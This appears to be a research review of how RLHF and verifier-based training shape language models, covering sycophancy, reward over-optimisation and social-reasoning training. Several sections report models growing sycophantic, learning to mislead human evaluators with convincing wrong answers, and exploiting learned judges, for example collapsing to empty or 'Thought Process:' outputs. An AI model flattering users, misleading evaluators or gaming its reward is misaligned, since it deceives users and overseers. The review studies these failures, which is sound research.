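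Under both explanations, the spurious rewards amplified something already in the model, either a way of solving problems or memorized answers. This supports the reweighting view, but it also makes a score gain weaker evidence that the reward measured something useful, which is what a developer would normally conclude from a gain of 21 points. The finding that Qwen tolerates flipped rewards also needs qualifying, because Qwen's scores can rise without any useful reward.

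RLHF might make a chatbot's most common style of reply more frequent for reasons unrelated to what raters liked, since PPO also clips its updates. But we don't yet know whether the same drift occurs in chat training, because these experiments all used mathematics and nearly all the surprising gains came from one family of models.

### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Under the covariance theorem, training makes agreement more common when agreeing responses earn larger reward factors. Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement. In some of their prompts, the user asks a factual question and adds a view. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes, but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

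The model answered each prompt 128 times, 64 times with a system prompt telling it to support the user's view and 64 times with one telling it to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average, which is a positive reward tilt. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models regardless of size.

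These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts but agreement on a large minority, a pattern that an overall accuracy score would hide.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They separated prompts with a positive tilt from those with a negative one, sampled new responses from a different, supervised fine-tuned model, and used best-of-N to choose among them. As N grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on positive-tilt prompts and less often on negative-tilt prompts. Some of this is close to guaranteed, because the same reward model both defined the tilt and chose the responses. The result is still informative because scores on one model's responses predicted what would happen with another's.

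Shapira and colleagues also found that a PPO-trained version of the supervised model was more sycophantic than the supervised model itself. This is only weak support for the theory, because if the reward tilts towards correction on most prompts, the overall rate could just as well have fallen. Both models were public ones, so the comparison can't show that the tilt they measured caused the increase. The PPO version may have learned from a reward with a different tilt, or carried agreeableness over from other kinds of prompt.

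The estimate of 30% to 40% has weaknesses too. A model instructed to support the user probably also sounds warmer and more certain, and a reward model might be responding to the warmth and certainty. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not control for length or emotional tone. Responses written under such an instruction may also differ from those a chat model would give without it. Some prompts contain no mistake. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user's guess is correct, so agreeing would do no harm there.

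Their proposed remedy, a penalty just large enough to stop agreement from increasing, remains theoretical. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. Nobody has yet shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

### Sycophancy before RLHF

The starting model determines how much agreement with the user there is to amplify, and researchers have disagreed about how much that is. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions the user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests, which covered opinions about language research, with OpenAI's base models and found little or no such tendency. Only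 later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

A third set of results fell in between. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the same kind of question. Larger models repeated the user's opinion more often, and instruction tuning increased the tendency at every size. This tuning was supervised training on example tasks, with no reward for pleasing people. The paper suggests that these examples may not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions.

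Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Whether a model changes its answer depends both on how strongly the user's suggestion affects it and on how strongly it favored its original answer. The paper measures these separately, using multiple-choice questions. The model's "lead" is the logarithm of the ratio of its own answer's probability to that of the option the user suggests. The "push" is how much the suggestion reduces this lead.

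Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and a wrong answer 10%. Its lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio, is 2.1. The user then suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 60% and 30%. This push of 1.4 cuts the lead to 0.7, but the model's answer doesn't change. A firmer model that began at 98% and 0.5% would have a lead of 5.3, so it would take a push almost four times as strong as this one to make it switch.

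Yao and colleagues tested 13 open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at stages from base model to finished release. In every base model, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion already influenced the answer more than a sentence that merely mentioned the option. The finished models ranked sources in nearly the same order, although credible sources gained much more influence in three of the five families. Training after the base stage also multiplied the lead of the models' preferred answers over the alternatives by between two and twenty. As a result, many finished models changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though they gave the user's claim no less weight.

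The result was different in conversation, when the user answered a correct response with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their answers. The finished models, which had been through further training, dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user named a specific wrong answer in that reply, the finished models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. The same suggestion changed only 12% to 52% of their answers when it came before the question. Most of the finished models gave up firm answers nearly as readily as loose ones. Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence would be harder to move when it was more certain.

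The models already tended to give in to challenges after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT model gave in the most, and the next stage, DPO on comparisons, reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. So preference training can increase or reduce the tendency, and an SFT model may already be quite sycophantic when RLHF begins. Example dialogues in which an assistant apologises and corrects itself could plausibly teach this behaviour, but Yao and colleagues did not trace it to particular data.

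These results reconcile some of the earlier studies but don't resolve the original dispute. Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist both measured agreement with an opinion stated before the question, so the difference between single messages and conversations can't explain why they disagreed. They tested different companies' models, and the pretraining text may have differed in ways that outsiders can't see. The new measurements cover multiple-choice answers read from a single token, and a model that reasons before it answers might resist pressure better.

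Few experiments track sycophancy during reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) did so with a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained to maximise a preference model's score. Sycophancy increased during training in the assistant's feedback on writing, which it adjusted to match the user's opinion, and in its factual answers, which it changed to fit the user's suggestion. A third kind of sycophancy, repeating a mistake the user had made in passing, showed no clear trend. Tracking a training run gives better evidence about reinforcement learning than comparing base and finished models, and the result fits the theory, under which one reward can favour some forms of agreement and not others.

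### When approval and correctness come apart

A model can win approval without being right by being sycophantic, or by writing a wrong answer whose errors the evaluator can't detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied the second case on question answering and programming, where the researchers could check the answers but the human evaluators found it difficult. RLHF with an imperfect reward made the models more convincing to the evaluators without making them more correct. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but persuasive mistakes earned reward, so training made them more common.

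Models were also trained on the true reward, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

In the two runs, approval and correctness diverged in both directions. A more accurate model can be less well liked, so a developer who judged these runs by human ratings might have chosen the less accurate one. These results don't establish that training on correctness alone is enough. A user who can't follow an explanation has some reason to distrust it, and in that respect the evaluators' uncertainty was sensible. Questions with known answers are also an easy case, because someone can check whether the answers people approve of are correct.

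The best-known public example of approval going wrong is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update because, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's published account, in which OpenAI attributes the problem to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals during training.

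That explanation matches the theory well, since a flattering reply pleases at once and any harm comes later. But this is a single case, reported by the company that made the product. There is no comparison run in which only the weight on those signals differed, so we can't tell how much of the flattery they caused and how much was already there. The case does show that the problem can occur in a widely used chatbot as well as in small research models.

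### Pushing an imperfect reward too far

Training that optimizes strongly enough for a reward model's scores can go wrong even if the model scores nearly every reply correctly. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 replies a starting model gives to a request for advice are ordinary, and the reward model ranks them sensibly, with no score above 1. The remaining reply tells the user that they are a rare genius who needs no advice, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 3.

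With best-of-4, the flattering reply is among the candidates only 0.4% of the time, and users mostly get the better ordinary replies. With best-of-1,000, it appears and is chosen 63% of the time, rising to 98% with best-of-4,000. Training with a KL penalty has the same problem. If every ordinary reply scores 1, ideal training raises the share of flattering replies from 0.1% to 0.7% at β = 1, to 5% at β = 0.5, and to 75% at β = 0.25. The average reward rises at every step. The replies users receive get better at first, as selection among the ordinary replies improves, and then get much worse.

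This is called over-optimisation of the reward model. The standard study is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used one large reward model as the "gold" standard, in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised a language model harder against a smaller reward model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. The KL penalty is partly a defence against this.

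More recent experiments with learned rewards for mathematics show the same divergence. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Agrawal and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the score from a process reward model, which is trained to judge the steps of a solution. The training score diverged from the true results, and accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%. In another study Gupta and Joshi review, rephrasing a model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model, so a large part of the apparent improvement was in the wording.

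### Why a sound verifier largely avoids this

In the invented example, over-optimisation requires a bad reply that scores higher than the good ones. A sound verifier for mathematics never scores a wrong answer above a right one. A response that flatters the user but gives the wrong sum scores 0, however many samples the system draws and however small β is, so lowering β only removes more of the wrong responses. The model may still lose variety, or settle on the wrong answer to a few problems as Yang found, but not because the reward favours either outcome.

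This is one reason developers often omit the KL penalty in RLVR. In *Q&A 3*, a set of slides for his course, Lambert largely agrees with a viewer who gave this explanation. He lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the projects that set β to zero, and DeepSeek R1 as one that kept the penalty.

Real verifiers make mistakes, and it matters whether they accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Programs that compare final answers in mathematics mostly reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the responses these programs accept are correct, but that they reject 7% to 14% of correct responses on average. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, often rejected because the model had used different notation or formatting. Rejecting "0.5" when the answer key says "1/2" may teach a model to write fractions, but it doesn't reward a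 wrong answer.

A language model acting as the judge makes the opposite error and accepts wrong answers. On MATH500, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong responses, whereas a rule-based program accepted none. Models learn to exploit these errors during training. In one study, a judge tended to approve anything that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs came to contain only the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge had accepted. The subject was still mathematics, with definite right answers, so the protection against rewarding wrong responses had come from the checking program rather than the subject.

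The reward model in RLHF is more like these judges than like a program that compares two numbers. It scores the whole text, including tone and phrasing, and the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly.

A judge can also get worse as the model it judges gets better. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. The stronger model's mistakes were presumably more plausible. A human rater who can't check an answer has much the same problem.

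## What happens when prompts and rewards are varied separately?

RLVR usually trains a model on mathematics problems scored by a verifier, while RLHF trains it on chat requests scored by a reward model. If the RLHF model turns out to be better at conversation, comparing the two runs cannot show whether the prompts or the reward caused the improvement. The two can also interact. For example, a reward model's ability to distinguish kind replies from curt ones matters little when every prompt is an equation.

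To separate the effects of prompts and rewards, researchers need runs that change one and hold the other fixed. Yin and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, in the experiment where chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Across all their runs, mathematics scores rose by about the same amount whatever the prompts and reward, but chat scores depended heavily on both.

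### Five combinations and a missing sixth

Each run used 5,000 prompts. The math prompts were competition problems, and the web prompts were questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering. The chat prompts, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, had no reference answers. The verifier was a program for math and a small language model for web questions. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters. The optimiser (PPO) and nearly all other settings stayed the same.

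Two tests measured conversational ability. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and a language model judges whether each reply is better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The score is the percentage of wins, corrected for reply length. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 prompts and an early version of GPT-4 as the baseline.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
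|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half math, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

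The differences among the trained models on MATH500 are too small to interpret. Yin and colleagues ran the half-and-half recipe twice with different random seeds and got 78.6 and 80.6, a wider gap than the one between math training and chat training. On the harder AIME problems, math prompts with a verifier may have a slight advantage.

On AlpacaEval 2, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points with math prompts and 12.7 with web prompts. The gain was probably smaller for math because answers to competition problems differ in little besides correctness, while answers to broader questions can differ in more ways. Keeping the reward model and switching from math prompts to chat prompts added 26.9 points, so the prompts contributed more than the reward when the reward was changed first. Changing the prompts first would require training on chat prompts with a verifier, which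 is impossible because they have no answer key. The experiment therefore can't measure the effect of changing the reward on chat prompts, where it should be largest.

### How much of the chat gain needs a reward model?

Yin and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model. Training on math prompts with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, which is 45% of the rise from chat training. On Arena-Hard, the share was 71%.

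A base model is bad at conversation partly because of problems that almost any training on complete answers would fix. About a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Base's Arena-Hard responses ran until they hit the 4,096-token limit, but only 3% did after math training with a verifier. Math training can therefore raise scores on these tests considerably by teaching the model to answer the question and stop.

Yin and colleagues repeated some of the runs with a larger base model and with an instruction-tuned Llama model.

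| Starting model | Test | Before | Math, verifier | Math, reward model | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 68.4 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 43.6 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 29.9 | 35.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter model behaved like the smaller one. The Llama model could already hold a conversation, and the verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by only 2.5 points, compared with 14.3 for chat training with the reward model. So the claim that conversation needs a reward model looks about right for models that already reply sensibly, as they usually do when RLHF begins.

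### Why would chat training improve mathematics?

Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on problems that never appeared in training. The math gain must therefore have come through parameters the network shares across prompts. The MATH500 score had already reached 76.4 with only 1,000 chat prompts, while the AlpacaEval 2 score was 34.8 and kept rising as Yin and colleagues added prompts. Such a quick gain from so little math data suggests that training brought out mathematical ability the base model already had.

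This doesn't show that the reward model recognised good reasoning. Shao and colleagues' random rewards raised one Qwen model's MATH500 score by 21 points, so an experiment on Qwen models needs a comparison run with meaningless rewards, which Yin and colleagues did not include. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) included one in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 open-ended prompts, using the same Skywork reward model in one run and random numbers as rewards in another.

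Training the 3-billion-parameter model with the reward model raised its accuracy on the MATH test from 54.0% to 59.6%, and using random numbers as rewards raised it to 59.7%. Neither helped the 7-billion-parameter model. On five open-ended conversation tests, the smaller model's average rose from 9.6 to 28.8 with the reward model, but only to 11.0 with random numbers. In this experiment, then, what the reward favoured affected the chat gain but not the mathematics gain. The experiment partly makes up for the missing sixth combination, because it keeps the prompts open-ended and varies the reward.

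Jiang and colleagues used older Qwen models and a different algorithm, GRPO, so their result can't show that Yin and colleagues' mathematics gains would also have appeared under random rewards. Yin and colleagues offer some evidence of better reasoning from a language model's classification of the MATH500 mistakes. After chat training, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, while formatting errors were rare both before and after. But they counted endless repetition and other breakdowns as reasoning errors, so part of the fall could reflect fewer breakdowns.

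The type of reward can also matter more for mathematics than these runs suggest. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. Rewards from language models acting as judges gave better results than rewards from conventional reward models, including the Skywork model that Yin and colleagues used, both on hard-to-check problems and on easily checked ones. A reward model may be good enough to produce the first, easy gains but still work poorly for harder mathematics.

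### Training in sequence

Developers usually apply several rewards to one model, often in stages. When Yin and colleagues trained first on math with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model, MATH500 reached 83.2, the highest score of any of their 4-billion-parameter runs. Arena-Hard was 80.3, about the same as after chat training alone, but AlpacaEval 2 was only 48.8. When chat came first, the math stage lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 61.2 to 52.2. A second stage on web questions instead of math lowered it only to 60.4, so training with a verifier does not necessarily undo gains from training with a reward model. The two-stage models also had twice as much training as the others, which may help explain the high math score.

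Industrial reports differ on the best order for RLHF and RLVR. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, put RLHF before the verifier stages in models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They report that RLHF improved reasoning, partly by making responses less wordy, and that later stages rarely reduced earlier gains. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a slight loss of reasoning ability when RLHF followed RLVR, after which the developers switched to training on both at once. Yin and colleagues saw no such loss on MATH500 or AIME. The three projects used different models, data and reward models, so they don't establish a general rule about order.

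### What do the chat scores measure?

Language models, not people, judged the replies in Yin and colleagues' chat tests. The main judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, ranked the chat-trained model first and put its lead over the math-and-verifier model on AlpacaEval 2 at 31 points. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also ranked it first but put that lead at 13 points, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

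The chat-trained model wrote longer replies than the verifier-trained models, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval 2 compared with about 440, but length doesn't explain its lead. After a statistical correction removed the effect of length and formatting from the Arena-Hard scores, the chat-trained model still led the math-and-verifier model by 77.0 to 62.8.

A harder problem is that the training reward and the test miss similar faults, because both depend only on how a reply reads. If both favour telling a nervous presenter that they are a natural speaker, training will make such replies more common and test scores will rise. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favour agreement on a sizeable minority of prompts, and Yin and colleagues did not test for sycophancy. The tests also consist of single replies, so they can't show whether a model gives in when the user objects or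 whether its advice still looks good a week later.

### Thirty-two attempts at mathematics

The most direct evidence on whether chat training only sharpens comes from the 90 AIME problems of 2024 to 2026. Yin and colleagues drew 32 answers per problem from each model. The chat-trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts they report, scoring 11.7% against 7.7% with one attempt, 26.9% against 22.3% with eight, and 36.7% against 33.3% with all 32. On these figures, training with a reward model on chat prompts expanded what the model could do in mathematics, at least within 32 attempts.

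The lead at 32 attempts is three problems, 33 solved against 30. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so repeating the test could easily change the count by three. The results also differ across the three exams. On AIME 2026, the base model solved 11 of the 30 problems and the chat-trained model solved eight. That exam came out after Qwen3 did, so the base model's lead can't be due to memorised answers, but it might be due to chance with so few problems.

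Thirty-two attempts are also too few to rule out a later crossing, since Yang's controlled GRPO models fell behind the base model only at around 200 attempts. The chat-trained model's lead had already shrunk from 4.6 points at eight attempts to 3.4 at 32, while the lead of the model trained on web questions with a verifier grew from 7.1 to 8.9. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may also have lowered the base model's scores, since Yang found that a similar limit could hide a crossing.

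Even a curve that ran to thousands of attempts would measure only how the model does on mathematics. Chat training could leave the model's range of solutions intact and still eliminate a candid way of giving bad news. In these experiments, Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing conversational range, but they took the best of only five replies to open-ended prompts, too few to reveal rare ones.

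### Reasoning before a chat reply

A third difference between RLVR and RLHF is that models in RLVR tend to write out their reasoning before they answer, while models in RLHF often reply at once. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether reasoning itself helps in conversation. In their method, RLMT (reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking), the model first writes a plan and then a reply, and a reward model scores only the reply. Across 40 runs with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they compared models that planned first against models that had the same training but replied directly.

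Their best model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After SFT, its average over three chat tests was 19.4 with planning and 18.5 without. GRPO with the reward model raised these averages to 44.0 and 35.8. So reward training added about 17 points without planning, and planning added roughly another eight. In the other three GRPO comparisons that began with SFT, planning added 3.3 to 7.4 points, and one comparison using PPO was a tie.

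Models that had learned to reason on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points below the RLMT models on chat and creative writing. Learning to reason evidently isn't enough to make a model good at conversation. Reasoning helps most when training rewards the resulting replies, which fits the asymmetry in Yin and colleagues' results.

Bhaskar and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the reward model. RLMT raised a Llama model's chat average from 11.5 to 39.0 with Skywork-V2, but only to 14.8 with ArmoRM, another popular reward model. Yin and colleagues tried three reward models, and chat training stayed well ahead of the verifier runs with all of them. However, those three came from one family and learned from the same preference data, so their agreement shows that the reward model's size mattered little, but not that training would work with any preference data. The Skywork-V2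 run improved chat but lowered the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, from 61.1 to 47.7.

Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare the plans that their best model wrote before and after reinforcement learning. Beforehand, the model tended to lay out sections and subsections in order. Afterward, it more often listed the user's requirements first, grouped related ideas, and went back to revise. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from amplifying existing traits and how much from learning new ones. Most of the models had already learned how to plan from SFT on 6,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Runs that skipped this stage and began from base models also improved a great deal, so the examples weren't essential. But nobody sampled the base models enough times to see whether they ever showed these planning habits unaided.

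### Rewards from a checklist

Some requests are partly checkable, such as one for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns such a prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions. A language model answers them for each response, and the reward is the share answered yes, so a response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3. The reward depends on explicit criteria, as in RLVR, but a fallible model judges whether they are met, as in RLHF.

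Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts of this kind and tested it on IFEval, whose rules a program can check. Accuracy rose from 73.9% to 85.0% when a 120-billion-parameter judge supplied the rewards, and to 88.9% when the program did. The judge's rewards also raised the MATH500 score from 87.6% to 90.2%, although the training prompts contained no mathematics, while the program's rewards barely changed it. Yin and colleagues' runs also showed a small gain in mathematics after training with a learned reward on non-mathematical prompts.

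Splitting the judgement into items helped when the judge was weak. When a 20-billion-parameter judge gave one verdict on the whole response, it accepted 48% of the responses that met every rule and 34% of those that didn't. The difference, which Rad and colleagues call J, was only 0.14. When the same judge checked one rule at a time, J was 0.59, and the model trained with it scored 84.2% on IFEval, compared with 80.8% for training with the single verdict. With the larger judge, the single verdict did slightly better than the checklist.

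A checklist could cover part of a conversation. For the panicking presenter, the items might be whether the reply acknowledges the stress and whether it suggests something practical. But partial credit weights every item equally, so a reply that did well on four of five items and gave dangerous advice on the fifth would earn 0.8. Dash and colleagues caution that more subjective tasks may not break down into separate items.

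Dash and colleagues also tried letting the model in training judge its own responses. Training then changes the judge too, so the reward can rise either because the responses improve or because the judge becomes more lenient. Without safeguards, the judge became more lenient, and IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, a failure they call "always-yes collapse". Conventional RLHF avoids this particular failure because the reward model stays fixed while the chatbot learns.

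With three safeguards, self-judging reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The model voted several times on each item, a penalty discouraged it from approving items in responses that had failed overall, and it practised judging on examples with known labels. Dash and colleagues could supply those labels because it is easy to check whether, for example, a response has three bullet points. To label whether advice helped someone, researchers would have to find out what happened to that person afterwards.

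## Does reinforcement learning on social tasks add new behaviour?

Some social tasks have a correct answer that training can reward. If Anna puts her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them while she is out, the correct answer to "Where will Anna look first?" is the drawer. For tasks without a correct answer, researchers have based the reward on a simulated person's reaction or a language model's judgement of the conversation. Training has produced large gains with all three kinds of reward, but it is much less clear whether the rewarded behaviour was new to the models.

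### Questions about what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, with RLVR on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. HiToM uses template stories in which characters come, go and move objects, FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM uses stories designed to be difficult. The researchers trained seven models, one for each possible combination of the three sets.

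Accuracy rose from 27% to 91.5% on FANToM and from 44% to 83% on HiToM. On OpenToM, a fourth set that none of the models had trained on, the trained models scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the starting model. Even within FANToM, models that had learned to answer the two-choice questions barely improved at listing the characters who knew a given fact.

HiToM's questions come in orders. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks the keys are, a second-order question asks where Ben thinks Anna thinks they are, and so on. Training turned the usual pattern of difficulty upside down:

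| Order of question | Accuracy before training | After training on orders 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth (not in training) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model was exploiting a pattern in the templates, and Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found one. The answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. Following that rule alone gives the correct answer to 95% of HiToM questions, and to 99% of its third- and fourth-order questions. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of eight popular question sets, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training.

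They then trained the same starting model on sets without detected shortcuts. RLVR with written reasoning raised accuracy on OpenToM from 46% to 89%, while SFT raised it to 83%. They also report that RLVR transferred better than SFT to unseen sets. The failure that Sarangi and Salam observed therefore reflects their training questions more than the limits of what a small model can learn.

A more recent experiment suggests that some of the gain comes from connecting abilities the model already has. Models sometimes infer a person's belief correctly but ignore it when predicting what the person will do. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short if-then rules that link what someone perceives to how they act. This worked better than prompting, SFT or ordinary written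 reasoning on four benchmarks. Rules from the larger models also improved GPT-4o-mini's answers, though a rule that helps another model can still describe a shortcut.

Sarangi and Salam did not test the starting model with many attempts per question, and the main results of Zhong and colleagues are ordinary accuracy scores averaged over three training runs. Neither set of results can show whether training added new behaviour or made existing behaviour more likely. Pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct, would help little because random guessing succeeds too often. On a two-choice question, guessing gives the right answer at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. With HiToM's 15 options, it would do so within 32 attempts 89% of the time. A useful test would have to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

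### A simulated user's feelings

Emotional support has no answer key, so *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) took the reward from a simulated user. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, played someone with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, it updated a score from 0 to 100 for how the user felt. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the conversation. The starting model was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it was trained on 500 scenarios.

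The best version, which used PPO and planned each reply before writing it, raised the average score from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that reached the top of the scale rose from 2% to 42%. In everyday chat, which was not part of the training, the average rose from 37.8 to 62.1, while the MATH500 score fell from 77.8% to 76.6%. DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulator in both training and testing, so the everyday conversations covered new topics but were judged by the same model.

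Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score through fixed reasoning steps. These steps make the score consistent, but it is still a language model's estimate of how an invented person would feel. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empathetic dialogue as "inherently non-verifiable" and uses written criteria instead, on the grounds that a person may need reassurance first and practical advice later. Asking real users wouldn't fully solve the problem either. *Echo-N1* (2025) argues that the kind of empathy people say they prefer can differ from what they need at that moment, so a reward model trained only on their self-assessments will consistently give high scores to some of the wrong replies.

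The RLVER results give some evidence of what the starting model could already do. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in each reply. The frequency of "deep empathy", which includes recognising an intention the user has not stated, rose from 0.8 to 6.53 on their scale, so it was rare but not absent at the start. Early in training, nearly every strategy made the simulated user feel worse, but by the end deep empathy and praise made the user feel better. Counting categories can't show whether training selected the starting model's few good attempts at empathy or produced better ones than that model could write.

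The main results can't show whether training selected behaviour the starting model already had or added new behaviour. Running many conversations per scenario with the starting model would help, but the main results don't include that test. If every scenario had the same 2% chance of success, the starting model would succeed at least once in 42% of scenarios given 27 attempts at each. That would match the trained model's single-attempt rate without any new behaviour. But if the 2% came from a few easy scenarios and the starting model had almost no chance on the rest, no realistic number of attempts would bring it to 42%.

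Training with stricter simulated users provides indirect evidence on this question. These users accepted the model's approach 33% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary users, and revealed less of what they felt. After training with them, the model scored 66.4 on the ordinary test with planning and 19.8 without it, compared with 79.2 and 61.7 after training with the ordinary users. Wang and colleagues suggest that the strict users gave the model too little feedback to learn from. If so, the training depended on successes the model could already reach, much as reinforcement learning did in the reasoning experiments.

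Later projects have changed the reward without settling this question. *MICA* (2026) rewards the change in the simulated user's unmet needs after each reply, because a score that ignores change can reward a poor reply to someone who already feels better. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) tracks anger and trust, and is instructed not to change either very much in response to one nice sentence. Such rules reduce the reward for easy reassurance, but they don't establish which replies the starting model could have written.

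### Conversations scored by a judge

SOTOPIA is a role-playing environment in which two characters, each with a private goal, talk to each other, and a language model scores how well each did. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate conversations by GPT models. They then used GPT-4o to rate, based on the complete conversation, how much each remark had helped with the character's goal, the relationship and the exchange of knowledge. They trained a reward model on these ratings, with only the conversation so far as input, and used it for GRPO.

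On the 14 hardest scenarios, reinforcement learning raised the goal score from 6.76 out of 10 after imitation alone to 7.81. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 and GPT-4o scored 6.97 in the same role. Human raters also scored the model higher than one trained with an earlier method, 5.89 to 5.41, but the gap was about twice as large in GPT-4o's ratings, 7.81 to 6.84. Adding relationship and knowledge to a reward based only on the goal raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points but human scores by only 0.09.

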